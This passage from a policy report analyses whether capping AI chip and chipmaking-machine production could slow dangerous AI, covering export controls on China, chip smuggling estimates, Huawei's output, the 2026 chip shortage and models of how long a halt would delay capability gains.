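Governments have already blocked some data centres, which restricts where chips can operate, though the best-known cases were unrelated to catastrophic risk. Singapore paused new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of their demand for electricity and land. Since 2024 the Netherlands has barred the largest ones outside two areas for the same reasons. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking-water wells.

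In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national moratorium on data center construction in the United States so that democracy could catch up with AI. His argument was closer to one about AI itself than the arguments for local bans were, though his reasons were largely about who would benefit from the technology. Local bans do little to slow AI worldwide, because a company that cannot build in one place can usually send its chips to another. They do show that a government can halt large AI projects when voters object to the local effects. That support may not extend to an international limit on chips, which would leave most of the electricity and water disputes to local officials.

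### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it limits | Who enforces it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; undeclared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of memory; sales of chips and, more strictly, chipmaking machines; annual chip production, if the council chooses | The United States and China through an Executive Council, a technical body and their own intelligence services | Members agree that superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, for example after years of success in alignment research; a single state can leave with 12 months' notice |
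| Plan A | Sales to unlicensed buyers; total compute, under a shared ceiling that allows growth; progress in algorithms | The United States and China through joint audits and inspections, with either able to halt the chips | In the scenario, the delay lasts until 2040, when companies build superintelligence |
| Aguirre's plan | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP and running a system above 10²⁰ operations per second; clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more that lack current permission | National overseers at first, then an international agency as well, through features in the chips | The agency raises the ceiling if developers can give very strong guarantees of safety |

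## What have export controls on chips and chipmaking machines achieved?

Export controls are the closest thing to a real test of production control. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips and chipmaking machines Chinese companies can buy, and some of its allies have also restricted machines. The controls have helped keep China far behind the United States in AI compute, and China's best chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. But the world's supply of AI chips has kept growing fast, and the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average.

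### The rules on chips

In October 2022, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China. Officials would refuse most applications. The rule also covered chips made outside the United States if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment, as every leading chipmaker does, so TSMC needs American permission to ship AI chips from Taiwan to China. The bureau said it wanted to limit China's use of AI and supercomputers for designing nuclear weapons and missiles, planning military operations and monitoring citizens.

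At first the rule covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The bureau dropped the data-exchange condition in October 2023, so Nvidia designed the H20, which calculates much more slowly but has plenty of fast memory. The main test since then has been "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the controls apply to chips that score 4,800 or more, and to some that score at least 1,600. The H100 scores about 15,800.

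American policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the government began requiring licences for the H20 chip. China had by then bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s. The government lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

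The legal publisher JD Supra reports that in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China if the American government received a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now consider each application on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter may ship to China at most half as many of a chip as it ships to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users.

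The H200 is an older chip, but it was not obsolete. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters mainly used chips of its generation, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Even so, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a remark by Trump's adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the H200.

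These rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips in other countries, which was generally legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November 2026. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses chips under American export controls to supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

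The November rule also requires licences for most sales of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts for a social media feed. This exemption will be hard to police, because companies can switch the same chips from running recommender systems to training language models.

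### The rules on machines

The October 2022 rule had separate controls for chipmaking machines. It required licences for certain advanced machines, and for almost any American-controlled item if the seller knew it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such a factory, even to service a foreign machine. The limits on machines took effect the day the Bureau of Industry and Security filed the rule, and the limits on American help took effect five days later. Officials would still consider applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies.

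The United States could not restrict China's access to chipmaking machines alone, because ASML is Dutch and several other major suppliers are Japanese. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan began requiring export licences for some less advanced equipment. The United States revised its own list of controlled equipment that October in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

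In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment, including more equipment made abroad with American technology. The government also added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. The new rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This may have limited Chinese production of AI chips more than any rule on finished chips, because a Chinese designer can replace Nvidia's processor with its own but still needs HBM to go with it.

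American officials have also tried to stop Chinese designers from using foreign factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set procedures for foundries and packaging companies to check their customers. A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless the designer is on an approved list or the factory can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gave designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. An agreement to cap production could use much the same procedure, since a factory would have to classify a chip before deciding whether it counted towards the cap.

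### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC makes most of its newer processors. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In a later report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output rose to 800,000 in 2025 and will reach 1.5 million in 2026.

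Those totals overstate how close Huawei is to Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the calculating speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents of compute in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%. The difference is probably larger in practice, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

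Much of Huawei's growth has also depended on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled large quantities of both. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, about 430,000 would use stockpiled or smuggled Korean memory and another 80,000 newly smuggled memory. Half would probably use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), limiting the work they can do well. That leaves only about 240,000 with Chinese-made HBM.

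Memory therefore limits Huawei more than processors do. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend processors a month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers, so Huawei could have far more processors than it has memory for.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of processors on a wafer that work, but Huawei's designs suggest it is a problem. The 910C used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 uses two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the pieces smaller to get more working ones from each wafer. In the simplest model, defects fall at random and a single defect ruins a piece. If there were 0.3 defects per square centimetre, for example, about 14% of the larger pieces and 30% of the smaller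 ones would work. The real defect rate is unknown, but if it is at least that high, large AI processors are much harder to make profitably than phone processors.

The controls on chipmaking machines limit how good China's processors can be. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to expose each wafer several times with older machines to draw fine patterns, which is slower, costs more and adds errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its latest generation fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030, since China probably will not have its own advanced lithography machines before then.

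China still plans to build its data centres mainly with domestic chips. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a national network of data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese, with a target date of 2028. If a third of the $295 billion went on Huawei chips at $20,000 each, roughly the price Epoch AI expects for the 950, it would buy about 4.9 million chips, more than three times Huawei's expected output in 2026. The plan may therefore run late or use more foreign chips than intended, but it would give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed customer for years.

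### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or missing. Epoch lowered this total because some allegations might be false and some chips might never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, was that 25% of smuggling is detected, but it considered rates from 10% to 80%. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.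 The second estimate multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for sales outside that market, which gave about 700,000.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same cases appear on both sides and the result depends heavily on the guessed detection rate. Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its method for the Chinese side from that work. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, also started from the Center's figure and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

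Customs records provide a better check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a difference of over $3 billion in this product on this route is hard to explain without smuggling.

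The largest alleged scheme involved employees of the server maker Supermicro. American prosecutors accused them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked the company's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

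Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China illegally. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reversed this position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang told senators that he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into Megaspeed. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to examine some of its chips, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with the controls.

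Huang gave no total, so the testimony helps little with the question of scale, but it does show the weakness of relying on a seller to check its own customers. Nvidia earned money from every chip Megaspeed bought, and a customer that refused an inspection could keep buying until Nvidia or the government cut it off.

### The gap in compute and in models

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs and production data. If China also had 10% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that designers had sold by the end of 2025, it would have had about 2 million.

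ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher figure than Epoch AI. One of its analysts counted legal shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented Western compute, and reached 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need and got 2.8 million. The second estimate involved a lot of guesswork, and the colleague already knew the first answer, so it only weakly supports the first. Rented compute may explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's figure.

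China is further behind in the size of its largest data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The size of a data centre matters because a country cannot easily combine chips scattered among small owners to train a leading model, even if it has a million of them.

The gap between models is much narrower. On an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. The best American and Chinese models differed by 2.7% in performance in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). The two findings are compatible because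 models improve so quickly that a small difference in scores can represent several months of work.

China has therefore stayed within a year or so of the best American models with about a seventh of America's compute. Chinese developers can learn from published research, train on the outputs of American models and benefit from algorithmic progress made anywhere. They may also use a larger share of their compute for training, while American companies use more of theirs to serve customers. Compute still matters, because seven months may be a long time if AI is improving fast, and the country with more chips can run many more copies of a model once it has one.

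### Did the controls hold China back or build up its industry?

The strongest evidence that the controls held China back is the price of smuggled servers, which could cost Chinese buyers 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not have paid this if they could have got enough good chips legally or from Huawei. They also bought Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips in large numbers. IFP estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China that year and nobody smuggled any. It also estimated that allowing sales of one newer Nvidia chip, the B30A, would greatly reduce this advantage.

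The evidence that the controls sped up the growth of China's chip industry comes more from Chinese policy than from chip output. China restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again, apparently turned down the H200 at first, and is planning data centres around domestic chips. A government that expects foreign suppliers to cut it off has good reason to accept worse domestic chips. Chinese companies that once bought from Nvidia now buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei and its suppliers money and experience. But China was spending heavily on its chip industry well before October 2022, so the controls did not cause all of the industry's growth.

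The controls probably both restrict China's supply of chips and encourage its domestic industry, but at different speeds. A ban on finished chips creates a shortage within a year or two, while the domestic industry takes much longer to mature, particularly if its factories cannot buy the best machines. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about a hundred times as much compute as Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM. On this forecast the controls will still be working at the end of the decade, but it could prove wrong if China develops EUV or a good substitute sooner than expected.

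The H200 decision shows how hard it is to reverse the second effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Sales might take customers from Huawei. But the United States had already shown that it could withdraw permission at any time, and a new licence does little to remove buyers' fear of losing access.

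### The argument that chip policy matters little

Some sceptics think that who makes or owns the chips has little effect. If AI becomes extremely powerful within two or three years, they argue, factories planned today will open too late to matter. If it develops over decades, China will have time to build a full supply chain, and the countries that benefit most from AI will be those that use it widely. In the meantime, they expect smugglers and rental companies to supply chips to whoever pays the most, so a ban would raise the price of chips without stopping the supply.

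This argument leaves out the years in between. Missing a shipment of chips this year affects the models a company can train next year, and missing a lithography machine matters for longer. A tax can also be large enough to matter. Smugglers moved an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents over several years, about as many as Nvidia is shipping every eleven days in 2026. The argument is more convincing about policies to bring chip factories to the United States, since a new factory takes years to build and the United States can already limit exports from Taiwan.

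Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI compute, so cheap power can only partly make up for less efficient chips. The sceptics also argue that China can build power plants quickly, and that a chip using four times as much power for the same work can still compete if power costs a quarter as much. But Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and draws about 1.4 kilowatts. Running it continuously for four years takes about 49,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $4,000 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, before cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar of purchase price as Huawei's 950, a gap that even free electricity would not close. Cheap power may matter more for tasks limited by memory speed, where the two chips offer about the same bandwidth per dollar, but it would not relieve Huawei's shortage of HBM.

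Rented compute is a more serious problem for the controls. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can train a model much as it would at home, without smuggling anything. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule addresses this, though a company could try to stay below its threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres, or could rent through a firm that hides its ownership. Still, a rented chip stays in a country where officials can inspect it or order the owner to end the contract, which they cannot do with a smuggled one.

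### What the controls can teach about catastrophic risk

The controls could directly reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse. The October 2022 rule was meant to hinder China's work on nuclear weapons, and the November 2026 rule also mentions cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. But China already has nuclear weapons, and small groups that want to misuse AI can often download a capable model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. Denying chips to such groups would do little unless developers also stopped releasing dangerous models.

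An American company could cause a loss of control as easily as a Chinese one, and the export controls do not require American developers to slow down or test their systems. A longer American lead would help if those developers used it to be more careful, but Scott told the hearing there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", which suggests he wants the lead for another purpose. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the controls and also wanted to restrain AI development in the United States. Support for restricting China's chips is therefore wide, but it does not imply support for restricting chips everywhere.

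World production of AI chips also grew rapidly under the controls. Nvidia's expected output in 2026, 23 million H100-equivalents, is more than all chip designers combined had sold by the end of 2025. The January 2026 rule even protects supply to American buyers. So nobody has yet tested whether a cap on world production would slow AI. The seven-month gap between Chinese and American models is poor evidence of what a cap would do, because China could follow a leader that had plenty of compute, and under a worldwide cap the leader would be short of compute too.

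Some practical lessons from export controls also apply to a limit agreed between the United States and China. Chipmaking machines and memory are better targets for controls than finished chips because they are harder to replace. Inspectors would need to count stockpiles as well as new production, since Huawei kept making chips for two years with parts it had stored or smuggled. Rules that depend on a performance threshold need frequent revision, or designers will build chips just below it. Independent inspectors, rather than sellers, should check the buyers, because a seller has too much to lose from finding a violation.

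A joint limit would probably make smuggling harder for private sellers, though not for the Chinese government. Today it is legal in China to sell chips that the United States has banned, and Chinese officials have no reason to stop the trade. If China joined the agreement, its police could pursue sellers who now work almost openly. The smuggled 3% of world compute is already twice the share that Plan A expects officials to lose track of, and it would be enough for about 41,000 clusters of 16 H100s, the size at which MIRI's limit begins. Smuggling on that scale would undermine MIRI's ban on large training runs more than it would an American lead over China.

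Renting chips would matter less for a cap on the total number of chips, because a rented chip still counts once wherever the customer lives. Renting would remain a problem for limits on training, which need to cover what each customer does across all the data centres it uses.

China's reaction to export controls is weak evidence of how it would respond to a limit it had agreed to. It would have less reason to replace foreign chips if the United States faced the same cap, though each country might keep its own factories in case the other left the agreement. But China already has some of these factories, which makes an agreement harder to monitor. In 2022, a few governments outside China could have monitored almost all advanced AI chip production. An agreement now would also require China to admit inspectors to SMIC, Chinese memory makers and the plants Huawei is building for itself.

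## How much would fewer chips slow dangerous AI?

If factories stopped making AI chips tomorrow, AI would keep improving, because the chips already in data centres would keep running and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them. At the present pace of algorithmic progress, a complete halt in chip production would delay a large gain in capability by between one and five years. The delay could be far longer if researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms, but the evidence on whether they do is poor.

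### Installed chips and new chips

Limiting chip production reduces the supply of new chips, but developers can still use those already installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. That estimate assumes chips enter use three months after sale. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running. If production had stopped then, the number running would still have grown by a quarter to two-thirds as data centres installed chips they had already bought.

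The stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was at most a year old at the end of that year. If chips last five years, most of the ones added in 2025 will still be running in 2030.

Halting chip production a year earlier could leave the world with 60% less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the 2.5-fold growth continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, and 60% of it at any time will have been added in the previous twelve months.

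If chip production halted, the leading developers could keep growing by taking over other people's chips, but only for a little over a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20% of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. If they grew at OpenAI's recent rate of about fourfold a year, they would have all of it in 14 to 16 months. Such transfers already happen. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

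A halt in chip production would therefore affect universities, smaller companies and others who could not pay as much for chips as the leading developers before it affected the developers most likely to build a dangerous system, unless governments also stopped those developers from buying or renting other organizations' chips.

### The chip shortage of 2026

Chip supply already limits how fast AI companies can grow. In 2024 and 2025 the usual constraint was electricity for data centres. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, finds that the tightest constraint is now chip manufacturing. TSMC used about 70% of its 3-nanometre capacity in early 2025. Since late that year it has run those lines near or above 100%, partly by postponing maintenance. Customers have booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, as well as all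 the capacity of a planned Arizona fab whose construction had not begun.

Chip supply cannot respond quickly to demand because a new fab takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the large memory makers also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the boom that followed ChatGPT, because earlier booms had left them with idle factories. This is evidence that production controls could work, since a few companies' investment decisions have limited the world's AI compute for years without any government requiring it.

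Prices support the executives' complaints, which would be weak evidence alone because companies gain from telling investors that demand exceeds supply. Computing power normally gets cheaper as better chips arrive, but CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier. Some conventional memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025.

It is less clear that the shortage has slowed progress in AI capabilities. A company short of chips can limit its customers' use, raise prices, cut research or train smaller models, and only the last two directly affect capabilities. Anthropic, for example, tightened customers' usage limits at peak hours. The shortage is also mild compared with any proposed cap, since the capacity added each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year.

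The memory shortage is one reason a government might choose to limit high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than another component. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each expansion of HBM leaves less memory for phones and computers. Analysts expected the phone market to shrink by 13% in 2026 and the PC market by 11%. A cap on HBM would free some wafers for ordinary memory, and makers of ordinary electronics might well support it.

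### How long a halt would delay AI

Researchers often combine hardware and algorithms in one measure, effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method needs a third of the compute to reach the same result, efficiency has tripled. When hardware grows by a factor *h* each year and algorithms improve by a factor *a*, the time to a gain of *G* in effective compute is:

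years = ln G ÷ (ln h + ln a)

Suppose, for illustration, that hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and a dangerous system needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year and reaches that level in 3.4 years. If hardware stopped growing, algorithms alone would take 6.3 years, so the halt would delay the dangerous system by 2.9 years.

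A 1,000-fold gain is large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the evaluation organisation METR and several universities, relates compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. On the figures it uses, the index rises about 45 points for each 1,000-fold gain. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

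The threefold figure for algorithms is one of several estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list threefold a year for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and 3.5-fold and tenfold for the whole process of making a model. The delay is much shorter if the tenfold estimate is right. The table also shows what happens if nobody replaces chips that fail, assuming that the stock loses 20% of its capacity a year. That rate is also illustrative, because the real lifetime of AI chips is disputed.

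| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years to a 1,000-fold gain if hardware grows 2.5-fold a year | Years if hardware is frozen | Years if hardware shrinks 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.4 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 3.5-fold | 3.2 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

The faster hardware would otherwise grow, the longer a halt delays AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022. At that rate, with algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year, the 1,000-fold gain would take 2.8 years. If hardware were frozen, it would take 5.5 years.

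Because the stock of chips is so young, wear would probably cause few failures in the first years of a halt and many close together afterwards. Owners can also extend the life of their equipment when they cannot replace it. Meta has said it will keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it cannot get enough new servers.

A halt in chip production would delay a developer less if it could take over other people's chips. Suppose a developer holds a fifth of the world's compute, its compute grows fourfold a year, and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year. It would normally reach the 1,000-fold gain in 2.8 years. If a halt froze the world's stock of chips but the developer could acquire all of it, algorithms would have to supply only a 200-fold gain. That would take 4.8 years, so the halt would delay the developer by two years. A cap on production would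 work better alongside a limit on how many chips one owner may hold.

### Do algorithms keep improving when compute is scarce?

All these figures assume that algorithms improve at the same pace whether or not hardware grows. That is doubtful, because researchers test their ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

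Economists describe this kind of dependence with a formula that combines compute and labour into a single amount of research effort, F:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is the thinking that people or AI systems do, and γ sets the weight of compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing better experiments, but if σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and extra researchers soon have to wait for compute.

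The effect of adding researchers or removing compute depends heavily on σ. In an example where the two have equal weights, a company gets 1,000 times as many researchers, perhaps by running AI systems, but no more compute for experiments. If σ is 2.58 (substitutes), its research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5 (complements), its research effort not quite doubles, and no number of additional researchers would raise it further than that. If the company instead keeps its original number of researchers and loses 90% of its compute, its research effort falls by 54% when σ is 2.58 and by 82% when σ is 0.5.

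Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers look like substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

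But the compute needed for a useful experiment may grow as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. Such experiments have become more expensive relative to wages. They estimated σ at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

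The two versions thus produce opposite results for the same companies, and the data cannot settle which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This would distort their estimates if the true ratio changed over time, though not if it was constant at some other value. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which they say could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their headcounts include sales and operations staff, and they estimated many of the wages from job postings and salary websites.

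Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get and compare the results, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either. An October model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), covers AI replacing human researchers but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that complements are common elsewhere in the economy. This is only weak evidence that σ is below 1, because AI research may differ from other industries.

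If compute is the only thing that limits research, a halt would have a far larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that the yearly improvement in algorithms is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the level of algorithms and E is compute for experiments. A positive β means that further proportional gains get harder as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much extra compute speeds up discovery. In this model, the growth rate of A eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of capability.

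In this model, algorithms would keep improving if compute were frozen, but more slowly each year. Suppose they had been improving threefold a year while compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and that λ is 0.5, so doubling compute speeds up discovery by 41%. Five years after a freeze, algorithms would be about 17 times better, compared with 243 times better without the freeze. The 1,000-fold gain would take about 37 years instead of 6.3. This value of λ is a guess, and a higher one would make the wait longer.

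Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own compute projections, in which growth slows from about 2028 but does not stop. They measured AI capability by how long the software tasks an AI can complete would take a human. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. AI that succeeds 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

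There is also evidence that many of the best new algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing once they needed more compute than was available, and progress would eventually stall under a freeze. However, companies may have found large-scale methods because they expected to have more chips every year. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that work on the chips they have.

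AI systems that do research could shorten the delay. Whitfill and colleagues leave this possibility out, but it is becoming more important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining, without more chips or staff, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. From early 2025 to spring 2026 the figure was about 9%, and they think it is rising. If it passed 15%, progress in algorithms could accelerate even with a fixed supply of chips, and the table would overestimate the delays.

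Fewer chips would still slow such a feedback loop, since AIs that do research need chips too. *Plan A*, a July 2026 post by AI Futures Project suggesting further research, gives a best guess that an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AIs doing AI research) would take six times as long for a developer with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. With hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, a halt of two and a half years would leave developers with a tenth of the compute they would otherwise have had. An explosion that would have taken one year would then take about six.

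Freezing hardware would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress as well, so the estimated delay of about three years for a 1,000-fold gain is more likely too short than too long. The main exception would be if AI systems took over research and needed few large experiments.

### How compute thresholds erode

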